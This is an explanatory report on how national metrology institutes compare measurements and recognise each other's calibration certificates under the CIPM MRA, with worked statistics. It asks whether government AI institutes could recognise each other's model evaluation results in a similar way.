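# Mutual recognition in metrology and accreditation as a model for AI evaluation results

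## What it means to recognise another country's test result

Mutual recognition is an agreement between bodies to accept each other's results or certificates as equivalent to their own, within a stated scope. It is routine in physical measurement, where a factory can have an instrument calibrated in its own country and a buyer abroad will accept the certificate without measuring again. Several governments now run AI institutes, public bodies that evaluate advanced AI models, and these institutes have begun to examine how comparable their results are. It is still an open question whether they could accept each other's results, as measurement institutes do.

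A Korean shipyard provides an example of acceptance in practice. In 2002 Daewoo Shipbuilding and Marine Engineering won a contract from British Petroleum (BP) to build an offshore plant. BP wanted every measuring instrument to be traceable to NIST, the national metrology institute that keeps the United States' measurement standards. Daewoo's instruments were traceable to NIST's Korean counterpart, KRISS. Sending them to NIST would have meant finding replacements for at least two months, at a cost of more than $10 million. Daewoo did not send them, because Korea and the United States both belonged to the CIPM MRA, the 1999 arrangement under which national metrology institutes recognise each other's standards and calibration certificates. This account comes from *Korean Construction Company Saves 10 Million US $*, a 2009 leaflet that Germany's metrology institute, PTB, wrote to advertise the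 arrangement, so the dollar figure deserves some caution.

*What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) reports that Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an AI security institute. The issue drew wider attention there during a public debate about whether attackers could use the model Claude Mythos against the country's banks. Suppose the new institute wants to know how well a model can break into a bank's network, and must decide whether to accept the British institute's result for the same model. If it ran its own test, it would probably choose other tasks, word the instructions differently and give the model other tools. One institute might then report 40% and the other 55%, and nobody could tell from the two numbers alone whether the institutes disagreed about the model or had measured different things.

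### The vocabulary of measurement

Every measurement has a measurand, the quantity that someone intends to measure. Steel expands with heat, so the diameter of a steel shaft at 20 °C and its diameter at 35 °C are different measurands. *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology*, a commentary on the field's official dictionary, the VIM, says that analysts must therefore think clearly about what they are going to measure and state it at the start of any publication.

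No instrument gives the exact value, so a laboratory reports its result with a measurement uncertainty, which indicates how far the true value could reasonably lie from the result. The laboratory calculates a standard uncertainty *u*, which behaves like a standard deviation, and multiplies it by a coverage factor *k*, a number larger than one (IAS, 2022), to get the expanded uncertainty *U* = *k* × *u*. Laboratories usually choose *k* = 2, which gives an interval that should contain the true value about 95% of the time. If a shaft measures 50.04 mm with a standard uncertainty of 0.01 mm, the laboratory therefore reports 50.04 ± 0.02 mm.

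Calibration means comparing an instrument with a more accurately known reference and recording the instrument's error and the uncertainty in that error. A workshop calibrates its micrometer against a laboratory's gauge block, and the laboratory calibrates the block against the national institute's standard. A result linked to a reference through such a chain is traceable. *Metrological traceability*, an entry in JCGM's VIM, defines this as a property of a measurement result, not of a laboratory or an instrument. The chain must be documented and unbroken, and each link contributes uncertainty. If three links contribute standard uncertainties of 0.1, 0.3 and 1 micrometre, and their errors are independent, the total is √(0.1² + 0.3² + 1²), or about 1.05 micrometres. The reference at the top is often a realised unit such as the metre, but the definition also allows an agreed measurement procedure.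 The second option matters for AI because hacking ability, for example, has no unit to which results could be traced.

The other two terms are conformity assessment and accreditation. Conformity assessment is any activity that establishes whether a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. Accreditation is a formal finding that a laboratory or certifier is competent for a defined scope of work. Under the international standard that IAS quotes, a conformity assessment body does all kinds of conformity assessment except accreditation.

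### Four things that go by the name of recognition

The CIPM MRA, set out in CIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999), has two parts. In the first, the signatories recognise how closely their national standards agree, which they express as degrees of equivalence. In the second, they recognise each other's certificates for listed quantities and ranges. This recognition covers a measured value and its uncertainty, like the 50.04 ± 0.02 mm above, but not whether the shaft is suitable for any use.

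Recognising a laboratory's competence is a separate act, which accreditation bodies perform under the arrangement of ILAC, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation. ILAC's work passed to a merged body, Global ACI, in January 2026. A leaflet on aviation inspections from NITE, the Japanese institute that houses the accreditation body IAJapan, explains that the CIPM MRA ensures that the Japanese and American national standards are equivalent, while the ILAC arrangement makes an accredited Japanese laboratory's certificate acceptable alongside a NIST-traceable one. Daewoo probably relied on both kinds of recognition, since its own laboratories were accredited and KRISS was only at the top of their traceability chain, though PTB credits only the CIPM MRA.

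A certificate of conformity goes further, because it states whether the item meets a standard. Suppose the standard allows the shaft to measure at most 50.05 mm. With a result of 50.04 ± 0.02 mm, one certifier might pass the shaft because the measured value is under the limit, and another might fail it because the interval extends to 50.06 mm. Anyone who recognises the certificate accepts both the measurement and the certifier's way of deciding such cases.

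Harmonising rules, which means that two countries adopt the same limit, is different from recognising another country's test result, though people often discuss the two together. Countries with the same limit can still insist on doing their own tests. Two countries can also accept the same test report and draw opposite conclusions from it because their limits differ.

A letter from NIST (2004) to the US aviation regulator, the FAA, shows how an authority can separate these acts. NIST advised the FAA to accept calibration certificates from foreign institutes in the CIPM MRA on two conditions. The institute must have substantiated its competence for that measurand under the arrangement, and the stated uncertainty must suit the instrument's use, which the FAA would judge for itself. For certificates from accredited laboratories, NIST added that the accreditation must cover the relevant capability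 and that the laboratory's traceability chain must lead to an institute that meets the first condition.

The letter also describes a case where none of this would help. FAA rules required intensity measurements on flashing anti-collision lights to be traceable to NIST, which was then the only institute in the world with a primary standard for flashing light. Traceability to the candela, the ordinary steady-light unit, could not substitute for it. Even if the institutes fully trusted each other, NIST had no equivalent measurement from another institute to recognise.

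All four have AI counterparts. A government could accept a foreign institute's score, or accept that the institute is competent to run cyber evaluations. It could also accept the institute's verdict that a model meets a legal requirement, or agree with other governments on the requirement itself. Political appeals tend to combine these. In September 2026, leaders of more than 30 countries, most of them European, called for mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluation and common standards (Komaitis, 2026, *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*). Even with common standards, none of those countries would have to accept another's test. They could also start accepting each other's tests before agreeing on common standards for what a model must pass.

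### What an AI evaluation consists of

An AI model evaluation starts with a particular version of a model and a set of tasks, say 200 exercises in finding software flaws. The evaluator writes prompts, decides which tools the model may use and how long it may reason, and runs the model on each task one or more times. A program, a human expert or another language model grades the answers, and the evaluator combines the grades into a reported score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), the AI institutes' first joint guidance, calls these procedures together the evaluation protocol. Evaluators who follow the guidance record the model version, the version of the test code, every relevant setting and the company serving the model, since two companies can serve the same underlying model with materially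 different capabilities.

Small choices in the protocol can change the score substantially. If a model solves a certain kind of task on 30% of its attempts, an institute that allows one attempt per task will report about 30%. An institute that allows five attempts and counts a task as solved if any succeeds will report about 83%, since the chance of five failures in a row is 0.7⁵, or 17%. Both figures are correct, and the model behaved identically in both tests.

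### The Network and what its members have promised

The institutes already have a forum, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union declared a shared ambition to build an international network for AI safety science. The network launched in San Francisco that November, with the United States as its first chair. Its ten members are the European Union, the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul declaration but were not among the members. Kenya had not signed it but took the last initial place, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*.

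In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (below, the Network), and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presents the change as a sharper focus on the science of measurement. Members also have their own reasons for taking part. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists among the US aims technical practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

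The main published texts of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes contain no commitment to recognise another member's results. In the founding declaration, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the signatories said they would try to promote "complementarity and interoperability" in their methods, and might exchange evaluations or create them jointly. The Network's *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) calls for reproducible assessments that outsiders can verify. It also reserves each member's "flexibility to conduct, apply, and adapt" any risk assessment, which, if anything, weighs against recognition.

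The later texts are more technical but no more binding. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by the British institute AISI in February 2026, records agreement that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to replicate the results. The participants had not agreed on how flexible a common report template should be. The July 2026 guidance does not cover how to interpret results. It also excludes tests of a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents (systems that use tools and act in many steps) and studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task. Those are some of the evaluations for which a government worried about misuse would most want to use another country's results. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) expresses the hope that agreed practice will "enhance comparability".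 Recognition requires comparable results, but members can compare results without agreeing to rely on them.

The CIPM MRA is not a treaty and creates no binding rights or obligations in national or international law, so the lack of a treaty does not explain the gap between metrology and AI evaluation. It covers the institutes that sign it, not necessarily the regulators in their countries, and each institute remains responsible for its own measurements. It has still grown to 258 participating institutes, including 98 national metrology institutes, according to *CIPM MRA participants*, published by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), which coordinates the arrangement. The heads of the AI institutes could sign a similar non-binding arrangement if their governments approved. It would be harder to establish what they were recognising. The metrologists meant their arrangement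 to "extend and consolidate" existing confidence that rested on the shared SI units, and AI institutes do not yet have such confidence to build on.

### What recognition would save, and what it would risk

In metrology the saving is mostly commercial. As tariffs fell in the late twentieth century, other barriers to trade drew more attention. BIPM's *CIPM MRA Review* (2015) lists the need for measurements that trading partners would accept as one reason for the arrangement. Daewoo's two months and $10 million illustrate that need.

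Testing an AI model requires skilled evaluators, computing power and access to the model, ideally before its release. These are all scarce, even though the model doesn't have to be shipped overseas. Komaitis observes that too few institutions can independently test and challenge the most advanced systems. If 30 countries made testing before deployment mandatory and each insisted on running its own tests, they would compete for the same few specialists, and a developer would face the same cyber test many times. Recognition would let a small institute accept a sound result from another country and use its staff to test something no one else will, such as how well a model's safeguards work in the local language.

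The main danger is that countries accepting a result would also accept any mistake in it. Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings until the test shows what the model can do at the level of interest, and a test can badly underestimate a model if the evaluator does this poorly. Suppose one institute makes this mistake and wrongly reports that a model cannot plan a serious cyberattack. If the other nine members accept the finding, ten governments will hold the same false belief, and nobody will run the independent second test that might have exposed the error by producing a different result.

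Secrecy makes this worse. The Canadian institute's post *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by ISED, asks evaluators to give enough information for others to understand and trust their results. But according to AISI's summary, the post also supports withholding sensitive details, such as test sets on biological or cyber hazards and successful methods of breaking a model's safeguards. Withholding these from the public is sensible. However, unless institutes share them in confidence, the accepting government would have to rely on a foreign finding in the fields where it can inspect the least.

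Another, slower risk is dependence. Komaitis warns that governments may come to depend on AI companies for the evidence they need to regulate those companies. A country that only accepted foreign results could come to depend instead on one or two large institutes abroad, and in time it would have no staff who could recognise a bad evaluation.

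## How national metrology institutes compare their measurements

National metrology institutes guard against each other's mistakes by measuring the same object and publishing how far their results differ. *The Critical Role of International Comparisons in Global Metrology System* (Salzenstein, Wu and Pavlyuchenko, 2025) traces this practice to 1889, when BIPM compared many countries' copies of the metre bar and the kilogram with the international prototypes. In 1999, the CIPM MRA formalized the practice as the key comparison. The current rules are in BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021).

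### From the choice of quantity to the submitted results

Institutes offer too many measurement services to compare them all. Committees of specialists, each responsible for a field such as length or mass, therefore choose quantities that test the field's main techniques. The plan for a comparison should state which services a good result would support, known as "how far the light shines". For instance, a good result with short gauge blocks might support an institute's claims about other short lengths but not about surveying distances.

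The committee appoints a pilot institute to run the comparison. Before measurements begin, the pilot writes a protocol that describes the object, defines the quantity to measure and lists the main sources of uncertainty that every institute must evaluate. The protocol also proposes how to calculate the reference value, with which the pilot will later compare each result. It leaves the choice of equipment and methods to each institute, because the purpose is to compare national standards as the institutes actually maintain them. Using different methods also makes agreement more informative, because the institutes are less likely to share an error.

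The pilot then sends the object, called a transfer standard, from one institute to the next. When a single object travels, the committee usually admits at most three institutes per world region, and the circuit should take no more than 18 months. The pilot measures the object several times along the way, because a change in the object would look like a disagreement between institutes. BIPM recommends carrying the object by hand, and its guideline gives detailed instructions on customs papers.

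Some comparisons use a star pattern instead of a loop. Since 2019 the kilogram has been defined by a constant of nature, so any institute with a suitable experiment can produce the unit for itself. *Realization of the kilogram* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of ten such experiments. Each institute determined the mass of one or two of its own 1 kg standards and sent them to BIPM, which weighed all the standards against each other. The institutes also checked their standards before and after the trip and found an average change of 1.6 micrograms (µg), much less than the uncertainty of the experiments.

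Each institute must send its result to the pilot within six weeks of its measurements. The result must include a measurement uncertainty and a full uncertainty budget, which lists each source of error and its estimated size. If these are missing, the pilot leaves the measured value out of the report. An institute that has never taken part can practise first by joining as a "pilot study" participant. Its result does not influence the reference value, and BIPM does not publish its name, but the institute normally cannot use the result to support a claim of competence.

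### What happens to an anomalous result

When one result is far from the others, the pilot invites the institute that submitted it to check its work for numerical errors, but does not reveal the size or direction of the deviation. If the institute finds no numerical error, the result stands.

An institute with an unusual result is not told the size or direction of the discrepancy, because most measurements involve corrections for which an expert could defend slightly different values. An institute that knew it was 15 nanometres too high could look for mistakes until it had found 15 nanometres' worth, then stop. Even without those details, the institute learns from the warning that its result is unusual, so Lewis and Eves (2022), in *Running of MRA comparisons in length metrology*, rule out changing a result more than once. The check should catch blunders such as a misplaced decimal point,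 not give an institute "repeated chances to 'guess' the correct value".

Once the participants have confirmed their results, the pilot circulates a confidential report, Draft A, that identifies each result by institute. After that, an institute can withdraw a discrepant result only if the cause lies outside its own performance, such as damage to the transfer standard. When all participants have agreed on the text, it becomes Draft B and goes to the committee for approval. BIPM then publishes the final report in a public database. An institute that thinks its result is unrepresentative can ask for a new comparison with the pilot or another participant, but the old result stays in the report. If the participants and the committee cannot settle a disagreement, it goes to the CIPM, the international committee the arrangement is named after.

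The rule on withdrawal leaves some room for judgement. In the kilogram comparison, China's institute, NIM, sent two standards, and their results differed by 195 µg. BIPM asked NIM to check its figures, and NIM found nothing wrong. One of the standards might have lost mass before NIM's first stability check, but Stock and colleagues could not identify a clear reason. BIPM and NIM agreed to use only the other standard. The evidence for this decision was weaker than the "clear failure" of a transfer standard, which the guideline gives as grounds for removing a value. The report still prints the discarded value, so readers can judge the decision for themselves.

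The pilot is the weak point in the blinding, because it receives everyone's results and usually submits its own.

### Calculating the reference value

National metrology institutes have no higher laboratory to assign a reference value, so they usually calculate one from their own results. *Proposed guidelines for the evaluation of key comparison data* (Bich, Cox and colleagues, 2002) sets out the standard method, which assumes that the object is stable, that the institutes measured independently and that their errors follow a normal distribution. Proficiency testing, covered in a later section, instead scores ordinary laboratories against an assigned value.

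If institute *i* reports the value *xᵢ* with standard uncertainty *uᵢ*, the reference value is a weighted mean:

*x_ref* = Σ(*xᵢ*/*uᵢ*²) / Σ(1/*uᵢ*²), with 1/*u_ref*² = Σ(1/*uᵢ*²)

An institute with twice the uncertainty of another therefore has a quarter of its weight. A chi-squared test then checks whether the results scatter more than their stated uncertainties can explain:

χ² = Σ(*xᵢ* − *x_ref*)²/*uᵢ*²

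If the *N* institutes estimated their uncertainties well, χ² should be about *N* − 1. The test fails if a value as large as the observed one would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

The degree of equivalence states how far an institute is from the reference value, together with the expanded uncertainty of that deviation. For an institute whose result is part of the mean, the two numbers are:

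*d* = *x* − *x_ref* and *U*(*d*) = 2√(*u*² − *u_ref*²)

Uncertainties normally add, but the sign here is minus because the institute's own result contributes to the reference value, so the two share some of their error. *A Bayesian approach to the linking of key comparisons* (Krystek and Bosse, 2015) shows that the covariance between them, which measures this shared error, is exactly *u_ref*². The variance of the difference is therefore *u*² + *u_ref*² − 2*u_ref*² = *u*² − *u_ref*². If an institute's result is not included in the mean, it shares no error with the reference value and the sign is plus.

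Two institutes can also compare their results directly, without the reference value:

*dᵢⱼ* = *xᵢ* − *xⱼ* and *U*(*dᵢⱼ*) = 2√(*uᵢ*² + *uⱼ*²)

The E_n score, or normalised error, expresses either kind of comparison as one number, *d*/*U*(*d*), which is the deviation divided by its expanded uncertainty. An absolute value above 1 indicates disagreement.

In an invented example, three institutes measure a gauge block and find it 20, 26 and 40 nanometres (nm) longer than its nominal length, with standard uncertainties of 5, 5 and 10 nm. The weights 1/*u*² are 0.04, 0.04 and 0.01, so the reference value is (0.8 + 1.04 + 0.4)/0.09 = 24.9 nm, with a standard uncertainty of 1/√0.09 = 3.3 nm. Chi-squared is 3.3, below the limit of 6.0 for three institutes.

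| Institute | Result (nm) | Standard uncertainty (nm) | Deviation *d* (nm) | *U*(*d*) (nm) | Absolute E_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 | −4.9 | 7.5 | 0.66 |
| B | 26 | 5 | 1.1 | 7.5 | 0.15 |
| C | 40 | 10 | 15.1 | 18.9 | 0.80 |

Institute C's result is much further from the reference value than the others, but it is still consistent because C claimed less precision. If C had reported the same 40 nm with a standard uncertainty of 5 nm, the reference value would have risen to 28.7 nm and chi-squared to 8.4, and the test would have failed. C's E_n score would have been 1.39. A comparison therefore tests an institute's claimed accuracy as much as its measured value.

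The same arithmetic would apply to the two AI institutes imagined earlier, which reported 40% and 55% for one model. If each had a standard uncertainty of 5 percentage points, the difference of 15 points would have an expanded uncertainty of 14.1 points, and E_n would be 1.06. Their results would narrowly disagree, assuming both had measured the same thing.

### A silicon sphere with two outliers

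*Density Measurements of a silicon sphere (1 kg) by hydrostatic weighing* (Eppers, Becerra et al., 2025) reports a comparison in which two institutes failed this test. Ten institutes measured the volume and density of the same 1 kg silicon sphere between 2022 and 2024, with Germany's PTB as the pilot. Each weighed the sphere in a liquid, where buoyancy reduces its apparent weight by an amount that depends on its volume. Customs problems delayed the schedule, but the sphere hardly changed, with PTB's first and last measurements of its volume differing by less than one part in ten million.

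The reference value for the volume was 429.366664 cm³, with a standard uncertainty of 0.000045 cm³. Four of the ten results show how differently institutes can fare:

| Institute | Deviation in volume (mm³) | Expanded uncertainty (mm³) | Absolute E_n |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC (Canada) | 1.84 | 0.70 | 2.62 |
| NIS (Egypt) | −2.50 | 2.06 | 1.21 |
| NIM (China) | −0.19 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| METAS (Switzerland) | −0.82 | 3.73 | 0.22 |

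NRC's deviation is only about four parts per million of the sphere's volume, but it is more than five times its standard uncertainty, so chance is not a plausible explanation. NRC was the only participant to use the calculated density of water as its reference, while the others used solid spheres of known volume. This difference is an obvious possible cause, though Eppers and colleagues do not attribute the deviation to it. The result from Egypt's NIS is less clear. Even if all ten institutes had stated their uncertainties correctly, there would be about a 14% chance that at least one would deviate as much as NIS did in volume. But NIS also had an E_n of 1.49 for density, which is harder to attribute to chance.

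PTB and its co-authors left NRC and NIS out of the reference value because their E_n scores were above 1. The remaining eight institutes had a chi-squared of 5.7, well within the limit. With all ten included, the published volumes give a chi-squared of about 39, against a limit of 16.9. Including the two institutes would have raised the reference value by only about 0.03 mm³, because PTB and Japan's institute, NMIJ, stated such small uncertainties that together they carried about 87% of the weight. The report still lists NRC and NIS by name, with their deviations.

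Because two results carry so much weight, it matters whether they were blind and independent. PTB submitted the average of three measurements, the last of which it made after all but one of the other institutes had reported. This could not have changed much, since its three volumes differed by at most 0.05 mm³. Three other participants used reference spheres that PTB had calibrated, so an error at PTB could have affected their results too. Eppers and colleagues calculated that the resulting correlations were below 0.1 and ignored them. But such a calculation cannot reveal an error that all participants share, because the reference value would contain it too.

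An error can also go unnoticed for years in a single institute. PTB's kilogram experiment relies on measuring the thin surface layer on a silicon sphere, and Stock and colleagues report that PTB found a fault in its analysis of that layer. Correcting the fault, which had also affected PTB's results in the 2019 and 2021 kilogram comparisons, raised its value for the layer's mass by about 14 µg. PTB and NRC differed by 50 µg in 2021 and by 28 µg in the latest comparison. The correction probably explains a good part of the improvement, so the earlier disagreement was a real warning, although it did not show which institute had the problem.

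### Linking regional comparisons to the global one

A single object cannot be sent to every institute in the world, so the global comparison is open mainly to the most experienced institutes. Regional metrology organisations, such as EURAMET in Europe, run their own comparisons for the rest. Some institutes take part in both, which links the regional results to the global ones, and BIPM recommends having at least two such institutes.

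An example with one linking institute shows the principle. In the global comparison, the linking institute's result is 4 nm above the reference value. In the regional comparison, which uses a different gauge block, a newcomer reports a length 11 nm above the linking institute's. The newcomer's result is therefore about 15 nm above the global reference value, although it never measured the first gauge block. The uncertainty of this figure has to cover the newcomer's measurement, the global reference value and any change in the linking institute's error between the two comparisons.

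The link works only if the linking institute's error is mostly the same in both comparisons. Krystek and Bosse make this explicit in their formulas, which calculate the two reference values together. If a linking institute's errors in the two comparisons were unrelated, its results would not connect the comparisons, and each reference value would depend only on its own comparison. With more than one linking institute, a change at one does less damage to the link.

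Under BIPM's rules, a regional comparison never changes the global reference value, and the linking institutes keep their degrees of equivalence from the global comparison. An institute that takes part only in the regional comparison receives a degree of equivalence with the same status. A country can therefore join the system without taking part in the global comparison, though its result will usually have a somewhat larger uncertainty because it is tied to the reference value through the linking institutes' results.

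### Comparisons without a reference value

The CIPM MRA allows a committee to decide, in exceptional cases, that a reference value is not appropriate for technical reasons. The report then gives only the differences between pairs of institutes. *Consistency measures for peer-to-peer comparisons* (Steele and Douglas, 2006) describes a way to test consistency using only these differences. In the silicon sphere comparison, for example, NRC and NIS differed by 4.34 ± 2.17 mm³, so their disagreement is clear without a reference value. The drawbacks are that the number of pairs grows quickly, with ten institutes forming 45, and that a large difference does not show which of the two institutes is wrong.

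The length committee has used a related scheme for regional comparisons. It joins several comparisons through shared participants, and no single comparison supplies a reference value for the rest. Krystek and Bosse developed their method for this scheme because earlier methods required choosing one comparison as the primary one.

### Disputes over outliers and overstated uncertainty

When the chi-squared test fails, at least one institute has probably made an error or understated its uncertainty, and the others have to decide how to calculate the reference value. In the gauge block example, if institute C reports 40 nm with a standard uncertainty of 5 nm, its result raises the mean so much that institute A, which reported 20 nm, gets an E_n score of 1.06 and also appears to be wrong. Without C, the reference value is 23 nm and A's score falls to 0.42, while C's score remains 1.39.

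One option is therefore to leave C out, and Cox (2007), in *The evaluation of key comparison data*, develops a method for finding the largest group of results that are consistent with each other. That group may still be wrong, because two institutes with the same faulty correction would outnumber a third that had measured properly. Possolo (2021), in *CIPM MRA-G-11 v1.2*, a set of proposed changes to BIPM's guideline, argues that a statistical test should only draw attention to a result, and that participants should need a documented, substantive cause to exclude it from the reference value. The exclusions of NRC and NIS in the silicon sphere comparison would not have met that standard, since the report gives only the E_n scores as grounds.

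One way to keep every result is to base the reference value on the median. Bich and colleagues suggest this when the weighted mean fails and the discrepant institutes will not correct or withdraw their results. The median of the three gauge block results is 26 nm, and it would still be 26 nm if C had reported 400 nm. But the median ignores the stated uncertainties, so a careful measurement gets no more weight than a rough one.

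Possolo's proposal instead draws attention to "dark uncertainty", scatter between institutes that none of their uncertainty budgets explains. One way to allow for it is to add the same extra uncertainty to every result until the uncertainties account for the scatter. In the version of the example where all three institutes claim 5 nm, the extra uncertainty is about 9 nm for each. All three then agree, but A and B have to accept much larger uncertainties, perhaps because of a mistake that only C made. This is fair if the whole field has overlooked some source of error, but not if one institute has done bad work, and it is impossible to tell which from the numbers alone. Chemists face this problem often enough that their committee's guidance, CCQM's *Estimation of a consensus KCRV and associated Degrees of Equivalence* (2013), covers several families of methods for dealing with it.

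Institutes also disagree about when to choose the method. Under BIPM's guideline, the protocol should specify it before there are any results. Possolo proposes that participants agree beforehand only on how they will choose, then pick the method once they have seen the data. This makes statistical sense because nobody knows in advance whether the results will be consistent. But participants who have seen their own scores can more easily argue for a method that favors them, unless the agreed procedure leaves them little discretion.

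National metrology institutes base their kilogram calibrations on an agreed "consensus value" instead of their own experiments. The mass committee chose this approach because, in 2017, the eight measurements behind the new definition of the kilogram were not statistically consistent. The committee updates the value after each key comparison and will keep using it until the experiments agree well enough. Meanwhile, customers in different countries get compatible calibrations even though the experiments still differ.

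Overstated uncertainty is harder to catch, because it improves the E_n score. METAS's result was four times as far from the reference volume of the silicon sphere as NIM's, but it scored much better because METAS had stated a far larger uncertainty. There is no sign that METAS exaggerated, but an institute that feared embarrassment could do so and would almost never fail. The weighted mean limits the harm to others, because a result with a large uncertainty has little influence on the reference value. Customers who look beyond the score can also see the uncertainty in the published degree of equivalence.

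Organisers can also set an entry requirement. The kilogram comparison admitted only institutes with a standard uncertainty below 200 µg and a peer-reviewed description of their experiment. Commercial interests provide a further check, because an institute that wants to sell precise calibrations has to publish a small uncertainty for them, in a claim called a CMC (explained in the next section). Lewis and Eves call for an investigation whenever the uncertainty an institute states in a comparison is much larger than the one in its CMC.

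## How a comparison becomes a certificate accepted abroad

A good result in a key comparison shows that an institute measured one object well on one occasion, but a customer abroad wants to know how well the institute routinely calibrates ordinary instruments. The institute states this in a calibration and measurement capability (CMC), which other institutes review and BIPM publishes. Members of the CIPM MRA recognise each other's certificates only within these published claims.

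### Drafting the claim

Suppose an institute wants to sell calibrations of platinum thermometers from 0 °C up to about 420 °C, the freezing point of zinc. BIPM's current rules, *Calibration and measurement capabilities in the context of the CIPM MRA* (2024), require the institute's CMC to name a single measurand, give the range and state the best uncertainty a customer can expect. The institute might claim an expanded uncertainty of 0.2 millikelvin (mK, thousandths of a degree) at the bottom of the range and 1 mK at the top. Readers can interpolate between these values to get 0.6 mK at 210 °C. The rules also allow a single value, a formula or a table, but not an open-ended phrase such as "1 mK or more".

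The claim must describe a service that the institute performs regularly, by a documented procedure, for any customer. Some institutes can achieve much smaller uncertainties than their regular service offers, but only for a few customers, usually for research. Those special calibrations are outside the CIPM MRA, and their certificates cannot carry its logo.

The institute must also show that its thermometers are traceable. It can realise the unit itself, or have its standard calibrated by BIPM or by another institute with a suitable published CMC. Comparison results are the preferred evidence that the claimed uncertainty is realistic, but nobody could run one for every service, so reviewers may also consider scientific publications, reports by visiting experts and work in regional projects.

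Finally, the institute needs a quality system, meaning the procedures, records and internal checks that keep routine work up to the standard it claims. A comparison alone cannot show that routine work meets that standard, since an institute may give the task to its best people. The usual standard for quality systems is ISO/IEC 17025, which also applies to commercial laboratories. An accreditation body or experts from other institutes can assess the system. Henson (2015), a BIPM director, writes in the background paper *The CIPM MRA* that one assessment serves both purposes in the Asia-Pacific region, where most institutes also hold accreditation. Henson also recalls that many institutes had no formal quality system in 1999, and that some took time to accept the idea of foreign colleagues routinely reviewing their work.

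### Two rounds of review

Experts from the institute's own regional metrology organisation review the claim first. They have no fixed deadline and can ask to visit the laboratory, normally at the institute's expense. The region's technical chair must accept the claim, and its quality chair must confirm that the quality system covers the whole range and the stated uncertainty.

The claim then goes to the five other regional organisations. The JCRB, a joint committee of the regional organisations and BIPM, oversees this round. BIPM's director chairs the committee, which works by consensus. Experts in the regions, rather than the committee, examine each claim through a shared web platform. Each region has three weeks to say whether it will review the claim, and then sets its own deadline for the review. A region that misses either deadline loses its right to review that claim.

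If every reviewing region accepts the claim, BIPM publishes it. If any region wants changes, the institute can submit one revised version, and a single negative vote then blocks it. When experts from different regions cannot agree, the specialist committee for the field can send its own visitors to the laboratory. The JCRB handles any remaining disagreement and can ask the CIPM to arbitrate.

BIPM publishes approved claims and comparison reports in its key comparison database (KCDB). Anyone can search it, so a buyer who doubts a claim can look up the results behind it. Once its claim is published, the institute can issue thermometer certificates with the CIPM MRA logo if it has permission to use it. The uncertainty on a particular certificate may be larger than the one in the published claim, because the claim is based on the best existing thermometers and the customer's may be less stable.

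In early November 2026, BIPM's *Calibration and Measurement Capabilities*, the front page of the database, listed 263 participants, 26,446 CMCs, 1,288 key comparisons and 783 supplementary comparisons. Supplementary comparisons cover needs that key comparisons do not. There were about 13 CMCs per comparison, counting key and supplementary comparisons combined, although one comparison can support claims by many institutes.

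### Recognising a claim without vouching for the institute

This system recognises institutes for specific kinds of measurement, so nobody has to decide whether a foreign institute is good in general. For example, Canada has designated a company, TransCanada Calibrations, as one of its participating institutes, but BIPM lists it only for the flow of pressurised natural gas. Its gas flow certificates can have the same standing as those of a large national institute, but a thermometer certificate from the company would have no standing under the system.

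The same limits apply to famous institutes. The institute in the example would have to go through both rounds of review again to extend its thermometer service to 660 °C, however well it had done at 420 °C, or to claim a smaller uncertainty. It would need only its regional chair's confirmation to narrow the range or increase the uncertainty.

An AI institute's claim could be similarly narrow. It might cover one kind of hacking test, on models the institute can access in a certain way, with a stated uncertainty. Other institutes could accept that claim and still reject the same institute's results on biological hazards.

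### What the signatories promise

Institute directors sign the CIPM MRA with the approval of the appropriate national authorities. They accept the procedure for building the database and commit to recognising the comparison results and CMCs in it. An institute can also sign only the part on national standards, without recognising other institutes' certificates.

None of this is legally binding, since the text is a technical arrangement among directors, not a treaty. Each institute is solely responsible for its own measurements, and CIPM says that it, BIPM, the specialist committees and the regional organisations take no responsibility for the stated uncertainties. If a Korean certificate were wrong, the arrangement would give the customer no claim against the American institute that recognised it or the experts who reviewed the CMC.

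A signatory can leave with six months' notice and make other recognition agreements at any time. The main penalty for poor work is therefore the loss of a published claim, which matters to an institute whose customers depend on it. The directors could not commit their countries' regulators to recognising the certificates. In 1999 the member states' General Conference invited governments to encourage other authorities to recognise them, but did not require it.

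The arrangement was slow to negotiate despite its modest legal form. Henson dates the first tentative ideas for central coordination to 1986, thirteen years before the signing. In 1997 the directors discussed a draft line by line. They had to settle what equivalence meant, how to set reference values and which quality systems to accept. These questions would have been just as difficult in a treaty.

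### When the evidence fails

If a comparison contradicts an institute's published CMC, the institute is primarily responsible for correcting it. It can increase the stated uncertainty, show within six months that it has dealt with the cause, withdraw the claim temporarily or delete it. The 1999 text also provides for a note in the database if a significant deviation remains unresolved.

Temporarily withdrawing a claim is called "greying out". The claim disappears from the public website but stays in the database for up to five years. The institute can reinstate it by showing that it has found and solved the problem; otherwise the claim is lost. A published claim must also be greyed out if a specialist committee doubts it and wants experts to visit, but the parties cannot agree on a visit within a year.

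*CCT WG-CMC Meeting* (Bojkovski, 2026), a presentation to the thermometry committee's working group on CMCs, lists 33 greyed-out temperature claims, compared with 3,126 published ones. Six of the 33 are from the United States. Greyed-out claims are not necessarily faulty, because an institute can also grey out a claim when it pauses a service.

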